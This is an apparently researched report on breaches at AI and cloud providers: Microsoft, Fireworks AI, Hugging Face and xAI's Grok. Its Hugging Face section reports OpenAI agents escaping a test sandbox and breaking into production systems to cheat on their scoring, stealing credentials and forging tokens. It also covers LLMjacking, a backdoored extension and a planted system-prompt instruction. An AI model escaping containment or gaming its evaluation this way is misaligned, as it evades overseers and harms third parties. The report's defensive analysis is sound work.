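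The board also saw an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 as a sign that the company had still not given security enough priority. A group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read highly sensitive corporate email. Nearly two months later, Microsoft added that the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems.

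The board had not investigated the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, so it could not say whether it had the same cause as the Storm-0558 breach. Microsoft is a prime target for foreign intelligence services, and even a well-run company in its position might suffer two serious intrusions within a year. Midnight Blizzard is good evidence that Microsoft still had dangerous weaknesses, but weaker evidence of why it had them.

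Microsoft's cooperation counts in its favour. Robert Silvers, the board's chair, said in an interview that the company had answered every question as well as it could (*DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*, Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that the board had no power to compel evidence. Much of the board's criticism drew on Microsoft's own briefings, so a more secretive company might have come out of the review looking better.

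Critics could also question the board's independence. Its members served part-time and kept their other jobs. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) called for a robust public process for handling conflicts of interest. Four members recused themselves from the Microsoft review, including the usual deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google. Her replacement, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. Government ethics lawyers approved all twelve members who took part, eight of whom were federal officials.

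Those officials had an interest in a review that concentrated on Microsoft, because government departments were among the main victims and most had bought licences without the logs they needed. Google supplied the account of its own better defences and some of the evidence linking Storm-0558 to the 2009 attacks. None of this makes the findings wrong, and Microsoft itself confirmed the central facts about the key, the missing check and the late correction.

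The evidence clearly supports the narrow conclusion that for years Microsoft gave its consumer signing keys too little protection for the access they provided. The wider claim about Microsoft's culture is less certain, because neglect of one old system need not reflect the whole company. The best evidence for that claim is Microsoft's failure to correct its post. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, since Microsoft knew at the time that its customers were relying on a mistaken account.

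### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board finished its review. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft promised to move its identity signing keys into hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold a key and sign with it internally. After the board published its findings, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security ahead of new products, and Microsoft tied part of senior managers' pay to security goals. According to Silvers, the company agreed to carry out every recommendation.

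By September 2024 Microsoft had repaired the most obvious fault, the way it managed its signing keys. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* quotes its security chief, Charlie Bell, as saying that hardware security modules now generate, store and automatically rotate the keys for both consumer and work accounts. In April 2025 Microsoft's *Securing our future* added that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, which use hardware to shield a program's memory from the rest of the computer. Microsoft wrote that these changes guard against the routes it "suspects" Storm-0558 used, so two years after the breach it was still basing its repairs on an unconfirmed explanation of the attack.

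Microsoft gives more recent figures, from November 2025, on its progress page:

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID signing machines moved to confidential computing | Under way | About 95% |
| Entra ID tokens in Microsoft's own applications checked with its standard library | 90% | More than 94% |
| Services that use the standard format for security logs | Adoption under way | More than 72% |

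These keys matter to AI customers too. An insurer that reaches Claude through Foundry with an Entra ID token depends on them directly.

The figures are high, but an average can be misleading here because Storm-0558 needed only one key and one mail service that lacked a check. The remaining tokens may be safe, since custom code can also check them correctly, but that code could still contain a similar mistake. Microsoft gives no percentage for the two controls that would do most to contain a stolen key. It reports "high coverage for critical tokens" for stateful validation and says it has divided up "many key types" so that each key covers less.

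Microsoft's progress on logs is also only partly reassuring. It now requires its services to keep security logs for at least two years, and by November 2025 six of the seven main categories met its minimum retention standards. But if Microsoft had kept logs for exactly two years, then by the time the State Department raised the alarm in June 2023, it would have deleted everything from before June 2021. That includes roughly the first two months of the break-in through which it thinks it lost the key. The board's longer retention periods would have been safer.

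Microsoft has done more to disclose vulnerabilities. Between January and November 2025, it published 53 cloud vulnerabilities that required no action from customers, the kind that providers often leave out of the public catalogue.

Changes in culture are harder to measure. Every employee now has a security goal that counts in performance reviews. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that engineers' feelings about security had improved by nine points since early 2024. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time employees have completed a mandatory course that includes security. Pay and performance reviews could plausibly change what managers do. Course completion is much weaker evidence of a change in culture, because an employee can finish the course and still postpone a difficult key rotation.

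Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft set those objectives and graded its own work. The board had also wanted an outside check, so it asked CISA to find out each year which of the recommended practices the government's main cloud providers were using and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. The board could not push for this check for long, because the Trump administration dismissed its members, as The Record reported in *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

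## The 2026 breach of the model host Fireworks AI

In October 2026, three years after the theft of Microsoft's key exposed email, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which hosts openly available models for customers to run or fine-tune. At least three well-known customers lost data: the ride-hailing company Uber; Notion, which makes an app for shared notes and documents; and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

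Customers who judged hosts by size and backers would have had little reason to worry about Fireworks. Nvidia and AMD had invested in it. UNN, citing Bloomberg, reported that investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026 and that it was negotiating funding that could raise its valuation to $30–40 billion.

### Two intrusions in three weeks

Fireworks noticed the first intrusion on 6 October. Someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to read environment variables, where programmers often keep keys, in a limited number of customers' accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* reports that the credentials belonged to an employee. Fireworks blames a criminal group, which would make this a compromise of the provider rather than misuse by an insider.

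The variables came from evaluation jobs. A customer who trains a model on Fireworks can supply a small program, called an evaluator, to score the model's answers. If the evaluator calls another service, such as another company's model used as a judge, it needs the customer's key to that service. Fireworks AI tells customers in its documentation to put such keys in the Fireworks secret store and never in the evaluator's code. This is sound advice because programmers copy and share code freely. But customers who followed it added their keys to a collection that someone with the right Fireworks login could read.

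Fireworks warned affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a security bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Intruders later got in by another route, through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines and had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, Inc. Russia reports, someone used access from that incident to enter the machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it noticed the same day. Bloomberg's sources spoke of tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

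Companies tend to guard development machines less closely than the systems that serve customers, which is a good reason to keep customer data off development machines. In Microsoft's unproven explanation for the loss of its signing key, the key also ended up in a debugging environment.

Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges from internal accounts, made it harder to create new credentials without permission, and improved its logging. None of these changes would have closed the route through the cloud supplier, which Fireworks' customers had not chosen and many probably could not have named.

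### Uber's driving licences

Uber had set up a separate area of cloud storage to give Fireworks access to its data. Uber's own cloud security team oversaw the storage, which held images of drivers' licences and the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. Uber presumably used a model at Fireworks to read the images.

The intruder used Fireworks' credentials to reach this storage on 7 October, the day after Fireworks noticed malicious activity. Fireworks may not yet have known which credentials the intruder had, or what those credentials gave access to. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Uber immediately cut its data connections to Fireworks, and by 13 October had established that the intruder had reached drivers' personal data. Uber says the credentials gave access to none of its other systems.

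Uber had alerts on the storage, but none went off. In a filing with Iowa's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, Uber's lawyers explained that the intruder "used valid credentials and data flows enabled by the compromise" at the provider. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because an unfamiliar application was opening its mail, but the intruder at Uber got in the same way Fireworks normally did. An alert for unusually large downloads might have caught the theft, unless Fireworks' ordinary jobs also read licences in bulk.

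Early news reports gave very different numbers of victims:

| People affected | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 7,870 | Massachusetts (2,567), South Carolina (3,430) and Rhode Island (1,873) |
| At least 16,236 | All the states that had published a number when ITPro counted, including Texas and Iowa |
| 149,346 | Everyone Uber had notified, according to its filing in Oregon |

These figures are consistent. Whittaker listed the first three state counts in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers' license information in data breach* and expected the number to rise. Gil added up those three counts. Large states such as California had not given a number. Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026) then reported the total from the Oregon filing. The best available figure is therefore 149,346, though it may still grow.

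Uber's notices to the state authorities date from 10 November, four weeks after it confirmed the access. It offered the victims free credit monitoring and said it had found no misuse of the data, which is weak reassurance so soon after the theft. Unlike a credential, which Uber can cancel in minutes, a driver's date of birth can't be changed, so the stolen details will remain useful to fraudsters for years.

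### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion ran openly available models on Fireworks to answer users' questions to its assistant, Notion AI. It also used Fireworks to classify users' chats for Insights, a feature that shows a company's administrators how their staff use the assistant. The intruders got transcripts of the chats that Notion had sent for classification.

Notion took almost a week to find this out. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) relays the company's timeline, in which Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had reached a small set of data. A first analysis suggested that this was synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data,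 and on 8 November it confirmed that they had taken chat transcripts. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November.

According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*, TechCrunch traced the theft to the second intrusion, which came through the cloud supplier and the development system. If so, Fireworks had noticed the intruders nine days before Notion first heard of it and fifteen days before Notion learned what they had taken.

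Notion says the theft affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces, and that most of the transcripts do not show who wrote them or which workspace they came from. The text itself may still identify the writer, for example if they asked the assistant to polish a letter to a named client. Some users had also pasted in passwords and keys. On 11 November Notion revoked the keys to its own interface that it had found in the stolen messages. It could not revoke other companies' keys, so users had to replace those themselves through the services that had issued them.

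Notion's contract with Fireworks should have prevented this, because Fireworks had agreed not to keep Notion's data. HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク*, a Japanese repost of news coverage, reports that Notion's investigation found the data had stayed on the Fireworks endpoint, the address to which Notion sent its requests. Fireworks says it found no impact on its inference services, which by default store nothing, but it has not explained how the endpoint Notion used relates to those services.

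Both companies may be right. Fireworks' default could apply to its ordinary inference service, while Notion's classification jobs ran on something else. In that case the failure was a mismatch between the contract and the configuration, and Notion had no easy way to notice it because an endpoint returns the same answer whether it deletes a request or stores it.

Notion offers companies a plan under which its AI providers keep no data, but that promise did not cover Insights, so even customers on the plan may have had transcripts exposed. Notion is now checking whether its other AI providers keep as little data as they should.

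### From one storage key to developers' computers

The damage spread furthest through Cursor, which SpaceX owns. Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models, and had given it a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. The key was read-only, so whoever held it could copy files but not change them.

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises Cursor's incident report of 13 November, which describes how the attacker used this key to reach other people's computers. The attacker first copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of training. Some records contained credentials in plain text.

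With those credentials, the attacker entered software services that Cursor uses for its own business. Some of the credentials presumably belonged to Cursor's own staff, who would have used the editor in their work. From these services, the attacker took archived code, customer support emails, usage figures, summaries of conversations with the agent, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

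Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity. The company cancelled the key it had given Fireworks, replaced the exposed credentials and switched off some internal services as a precaution. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker already had a credential that could publish in Cursor's marketplace, where users download extensions for the editor.

On 29 October the attacker used it to replace the Claude Code extension, which adds Anthropic's coding assistant to the editor, with an altered copy. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the copy stayed online from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users received it during those 11 hours. Cursor blocked the attacker's last known activity on 1 November.

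The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The security firm Phorion, cited in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), found that the code added the attacker's key to those allowed to log in to the computer remotely. It then connected to the attacker's server and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like they held passwords or cloud keys. The attacker could use these names to decide which computers to access first.

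A mistake in the code limited the damage. The backdoor worked only if the computer's remote login service was running, and on most Mac and Windows machines the extension lacked the administrator rights to start that service. Probably well under 5,000 backdoors therefore worked, though nobody has published a figure.

Phorion said it had found the altered extension on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor and similar editors rely on. Cursor later reported that the attacker had put the extension into the cache of stored copies behind Cursor's own marketplace, and that nobody had compromised Open VSX. Cursor's account is more convincing because it explains how the attacker placed the file and which credential the attacker used. An extension that reached Phorion through Cursor's marketplace could easily have looked as if it came from Open VSX.

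The key was probably stolen from Fireworks in the first intrusion, which exposed customers' stored secrets, but it may have been stolen in the second. The session records covered fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users, and credentials leaked for fewer than 0.01% of its customers. A handful of credentials was enough to reach thousands of developers, many of whom had probably never heard of Fireworks. The percentages that companies often quote to show that an incident was small are therefore a poor measure of the danger here.

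### What customers could find out for themselves

Fireworks' public account of the first intrusion changed over the following month. Its bulletin of 9 October mentioned only environment variables from evaluation jobs. At that point, the company had found no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets, personal information or inference traffic. Four days later, Uber knew that the intruder had used Fireworks' credentials to reach drivers' personal data.

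By 9 November Fireworks had revised the bulletin. The intruders had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the company as saying it knew only about the stored secrets when it first published the bulletin.

That may well be true. Investigators rarely know the extent of a break-in after three days, and Fireworks acknowledged in its revised bulletin that the first one had been incomplete. Microsoft's case was worse because it left a statement uncorrected for months after realising that it had no evidence for it. Fireworks may also have meant only its own systems when it mentioned personal information, since Uber's files were in Uber's storage. But a customer that ran no evaluation jobs could reasonably have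 concluded from the October bulletin that it did not need to act.

How much each customer could check depended on where its data was. Uber and Cursor kept their files in storage they controlled and gave Fireworks access to it. Uber could therefore investigate for itself, and needed only four days after the warning. Cursor could trace the attacker from the shared storage into Cursor's other tools. Notion's chats were on Fireworks' machines, so Notion had to wait while Fireworks described them first as test data, then as possible customer data, and finally as real conversations.

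Even Uber needed the warning, though, because its alerts had not gone off and only Fireworks could know that someone else was using its credentials. Most of Fireworks' other customers presumably have smaller security teams than Uber's. Like the organisations whose mail Storm-0558 read, they must rely largely on the provider to tell them whether the intruders reached them.

### Why thieves want access to AI models

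Fireworks believes the intruders were LLMjacking and wanted to sell stolen access to language models. The security company Sysdig coined the term in 2024. In such attacks, the provider treats the thief's requests as ordinary use and bills the customer for them.

Wiz, the cloud security company that had also analysed the Microsoft key, traced two cases in detail. Both victims had lost keys through one of the platforms that intruders broke into that autumn. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), someone tested each key within 30 minutes of getting access to it. The test was a single request from a home internet address that was used to try several organisations' keys at once.

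In the first case, the key was then used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, the traffic jumped to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, all to Amazon's Bedrock service. Around 90% succeeded before the company stopped the traffic. The second key, which had restrictions, turned up a week later in what looked like a pool of keys for resale. A single address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

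Because each burst came after some quiet days, a company that replaced its keys within three days of the theft would have avoided almost the entire bill. But it would have had to know about the theft, and a few dozen extra calls a day are easy to miss on a busy account.

Wiz estimates that the two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful call. On 2 November, Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response company, Mandiant, published a report on LLMjacking that describes much larger losses. In some of the attacks Mandiant handled in 2026, charges passed $100,000 in one day, and some organisations' bills reached $1 million before they shut the thieves out.

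Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one of Google's cases, which involved a criminal service called Jet Night. A supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly a million dollars. If those calls account for the whole bill, they cost almost $2 each on average, some thirty times as much as in Wiz's cases. The number of calls is evidently a poor guide to the damage, since sending a long document to an expensive model costs far more than sending a short question to a cheap one.

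Thieves turn these calls into money through services such as Jet Night, which sells unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google doubts that Jet Night could profit at its price without stolen keys. Google calls such services LLM Mixers. They collect access from several thieves and route subscribers' requests through it, while separate groups often carry out the break-ins.

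In May 2026, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service began to limit them, according to a report by the security company CrowdStrike cited in Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's own customers.

Google and CrowdStrike both sell protection against such attacks, and the figures they publish are for striking cases, so they don't show what a typical victim loses. The upward trend is probably real, however. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* quotes Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group, who said the group saw only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 and a whole criminal economy by November. Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in the same year.

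This market makes Fireworks' explanation plausible. A thief looking for model keys would naturally start with environment variables. In one intrusion that Google describes, the attacker also searched a company's databases for more credentials. An intruder at Fireworks might have copied Notion's chats and Cursor's session records for the same reason. The explanation fits less well with Uber's driving licences, which contain no keys, although thieves can sell licences too. It also doesn't fully account for the Cursor backdoor, which was meant to give lasting access to developers' machines. No group has claimed responsibility, and the motive Fireworks gives is its own interpretation of the evidence.

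### At least fourteen platforms

Fireworks was the first case in a wave of break-ins that Wiz named "Black October". On 30 October Wiz listed nine platforms for building or hosting AI applications, all of which had reported incidents that month. It later added five more, including Nvidia's Brev, and the latest of these reported its incident on 5 November. Wiz also noted unconfirmed rumours of an attack on another host, RunPod.

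In the public reports, the attackers repeatedly targeted environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models. But Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and not enough evidence to blame a single group. In both of Wiz's LLMjacking cases, the same version of the same program had examined the key before the heavy use began. One thief may have taken both keys, but it is equally possible that one reseller tests whatever keys it buys. High prices for stolen access would also attract unrelated groups to the same kind of target at the same time.

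The count of fourteen is a minimum because it includes only platforms that noticed an intrusion and reported it. One of them, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident. Wiz alerted another, Northflank, on 30 October, and Northflank asked its customers to assume that intruders had all their environment variables and to replace every credential. Some customers later reported that strangers had used their AI keys.

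Northflank's warning was blunter than Fireworks' first bulletin and probably served customers better. Replacing every key is tedious and may break applications for a few hours, but Wiz's cases suggest that large bills begin within days, too soon for customers to wait for a complete investigation.

Earlier in the year, on 19 April, the web application host Vercel disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access. According to AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026), one Vercel customer, a small company with its own gateway, replaced its internal secrets and advised its users to replace their API keys. Attackers had also inserted malicious code into the gateway software LiteLLM, which remained a target. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers searched the memory of running gateways for the master key. Like Fireworks' secret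 store, a gateway is attractive to attackers because it holds many keys in one place.

Attackers may also have used keys from one of these thefts to help carry out the next. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*, a review of the first half of 2026, describes how malicious software packages collected developers' credentials, which attackers then used to compromise more packages. Other groups used some stolen credentials in attacks months later, so customers whose keys were stolen in October and never replaced may still be at risk.

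### A master key and a store of keys

Microsoft lost one secret that could open almost any mailbox on its service, whereas Fireworks held many secrets, each of which opened something belonging to one customer. A thief could use only the secrets Fireworks held, but those opened systems that Fireworks doesn't run. The breach exposed Uber's storage and, through Cursor, the computers of developers who were not Fireworks customers.

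Stolen keys are also harder to recognise than forged tokens. Microsoft could eventually identify Storm-0558's tokens by their signature, but the thieves at Fireworks had genuine credentials. They looked like Fireworks to Uber's alerts, and a request made with a stolen model key appears to a provider such as Amazon to come from its paying customer. The first clear sign of theft is often a jump in volume.

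Repair is also slower after a break-in at a host, because every affected customer has to replace its own keys at each service that issued them. The thief can keep using any key that a customer forgets to replace. In the Microsoft breach, the forged tokens stopped opening anyone's mail once Microsoft no longer accepted its old key.

Customers have more influence over this second kind of loss. They could do nothing to protect Microsoft's signing key, but they can decide which keys to give a host and what those keys give access to. Uber gave Fireworks access to a single storage area, and the company says the intruder got no further. Cursor's key was just as limited and also read-only, but it gave access to files in which users and perhaps staff had left other credentials. Cursor would have had to find and remove these before sharing the files, and nobody had done so for the old session records.

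## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A model host may also distribute files, and an intruder who can change those files may reach everyone who downloads them. In July 2026, three months before the thefts at Fireworks, intruders got deep into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used public repository of AI models. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

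Developers upload a model's weights to Hugging Face, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The site also hosts datasets, code and Spaces, which are small applications that Hugging Face runs for its users. A hospital might run a downloaded model in its own building so that it doesn't have to send patient records to an AI provider, but it still trusts Hugging Face to deliver the file that the developer uploaded.

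A changed file could harm the hospital in two ways. Some model files, and the code that often comes with them, can run commands on a computer as soon as someone loads the model, much as the altered extension did in Cursor's editor. Changed weights can also make the model give wrong answers, perhaps only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which ordinary testing could easily miss. File formats that store only numbers prevent the first harm but not the second.

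### Who noticed, and when

During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find a way to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems.

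*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The earliest actions took place on other companies' systems. OpenAI's August technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to the weekend of 11–12 July and the following Monday.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, linked several signals and flagged the compromise. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools raised signals during the attack, but the company underrated their seriousness and was slow to connect them. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, including at weekends.

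Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It said it was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data. Saying so was more useful to customers than the early reassurance Fireworks would give in October. Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack, and had reported it to law enforcement.

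Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several warnings about its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. The staff closed the route they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

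On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems started a separate investigation. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

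OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its own systems six days earlier. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

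### What the agents took and what they could have changed

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They stole signing material, the same kind of secret that Storm-0558 took from Microsoft, and used it to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account.

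Some users lost control of private data. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five datasets and records of search queries, but no other customer content. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, where strangers could have read it.

Hugging Face later revised its description of the five datasets. According to noze's summary, the company said in late July that the datasets held solutions to hacking tests. By early August it wrote only that their names and files suggested a connection to such tests. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that companies should correct their accounts in this way, as long as they date and disclose each change.

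The agents could also have done harm through Hugging Face's own software. With a stolen key, they changed a private code repository, submitted a draft change for review and triggered the automatic checks that run on such drafts. Nobody merged the draft, and the changed code never reached a release. If it had, and if that code was part of a package that users install, Hugging Face would have sent them the agents' code under its own name.

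Individual models were at risk too. The agents had found credentials for 14 users in a public dataset, and all 14 let whoever held them upload files under the user's name. Neither company has reported that the agents altered anyone's model.

The agents had no obvious reason to do so. They were mainly trying to learn how their test calculated its scores, according to Wijk and colleagues. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". As with Storm-0558, the damage was limited mainly because of the intruders' goals. A criminal group with the same access would have had two days, mostly over a weekend, to plant something malicious in files that other people download.

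### What Hugging Face checked

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It had also verified its published packages and container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software. By late July the company had gone further, saying that the intrusion had affected no models.

The evidence is strongest for Hugging Face's own software. noze reports that the published packages and images matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file. This is a good test if the agents could not also change the list of expected digests, because Hugging Face knows exactly what it released. noze also reports that the review found no unauthorised changes in the code repositories. The agents did change one repository, so Hugging Face presumably meant that no unauthorised changes remained after somebody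 deleted the draft.

Users' models are harder to check because their owners update them often, so a new version is not evidence of tampering. Hugging Face can search its logs for uploads made with stolen credentials, but only the owner can confirm whether a change was theirs. noze reports the company's conclusion about the models, but no comparison of digests like the one for the company's software.

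No outside investigator has publicly confirmed that the hosted models are intact. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, and OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings, but the published accounts come from the two companies involved. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved and did not set out to confirm OpenAI's other claims, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

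Hugging Face is probably right that the models are unchanged. The agents had little interest in them, and OpenAI's detailed records of its agents' actions also support this conclusion. A hospital that needs more certainty has to check its own copy of a model.

### How a downloader can detect a changed file

The simplest check uses a hash, another name for the digests that Hugging Face compared. The hospital can calculate the hash of its download and compare it with the one the developer published. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

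Software that requests a model from Hugging Face by name normally gets the latest version, so a harmful update arrives with the next download. The hospital can guard against this by pinning the model to one version using its identifier, a long code calculated from the version's contents. A label such as "v1.0" is less reliable because whoever controls the account can move it to another version.

A developer can also sign the model's hash, as Microsoft signs access tokens, and publish the public key for checking the signature. Because the host never needs the private key, someone who breaks into the host can replace the model but cannot sign the replacement.

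| Check | If the host is compromised | If the publisher is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Fails if the downloader takes the expected hash from the same host | Fails for new releases, because the intruder can publish a matching hash |
| Pinned version | Fails if the downloader trusts the host to return the right file and does not recalculate the hash | Protects anyone who pinned a sound version earlier, but not new users |
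| Signature | Fails if the downloader takes the public key from the host or accepts unsigned files | Fails if the intruder can use the private key or changes the model before the publisher signs it |

These checks depend on information from somewhere the intruder does not control. A hash on the developer's website is better than one displayed beside the download, and a hash the hospital recorded before the break-in is better still. Signatures on old versions also stay valid, so an intruder at the host could present an outdated model with a known flaw as the newest.

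On OpenAI's own network, its agents got the internal software store to save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name would have received the agents' version, but would have rejected it if it checked for the trusted image's hash. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine had run the agents' image.

If someone had used one of the 14 exposed credentials to upload an altered model to a publisher's account, the upload would have become a new version with a correct hash. Users who had pinned the previous version would not have received it. A signature would have exposed the change, provided the publisher kept the signing key outside the Hugging Face account. If the intruder had instead reached the machines where the publisher trained and signed the model, the altered file would have passed all three checks.

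A downloader can also trust the wrong publisher from the start. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes how an impostor used OpenAI's name to spread malware on Hugging Face in May 2026. The impostor did not break into Hugging Face. A hash would have matched, because people received exactly the file the impostor had uploaded. A signature would have helped only those who knew which key was really OpenAI's.

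### When the host fails, the copy remains

The hospital's downloaded model would have kept working even if Hugging Face had shut down for all of July. An application that relies on a hosted service stops working if that service shuts down.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with models that other companies run, but those providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

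A harmful copy is just as hard to switch off. When a hosted model is compromised, the provider can replace it once for all its customers. Hugging Face can remove a bad file from its store, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Some of them may have fine-tuned the model and passed the result on under a new name. A host such as Fireworks could also be serving the model to customers who have never visited Hugging Face. If the file ran commands when it was loaded, deleting it may leave a backdoor behind.

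Organisations that download models should therefore record the source, version and hash of each one they use, including the models on which they built their own. When a publisher announces that a version is bad, these organisations can then check within minutes whether they have it. Customers of a hosted service cannot make this check because they never hold the file. They would need proof from the provider's machines of which model is running.

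## Insiders at AI companies: the Grok changes and the Google theft

Some employees of a model provider can change what customers receive using their own login, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face before they could change anything there. In February and May 2025, unauthorised edits at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, altered the answers of its chatbot Grok. A Google engineer copied thousands of confidential pages about the company's AI computers, and Google did not find out for 19 months.

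### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

Grok answers questions in its own app and in public replies on Musk's social network, X. Like most chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to every conversation.

On 23 February 2025, users reported that Grok 3, then less than a week old, had a new instruction in its prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes it as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Until then, Grok had readily named both men when users asked who spread misinformation on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, and had not asked anyone first. He added that Musk had played no part and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

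xAI did not say when the instruction took effect, but Grok 3's recent release suggests that it lasted a few days at most. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the review before a larger update had missed the change. Babuschkin also remarked that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". That explains little, because a newcomer from any company could make the same mistake and a review is supposed to catch it.

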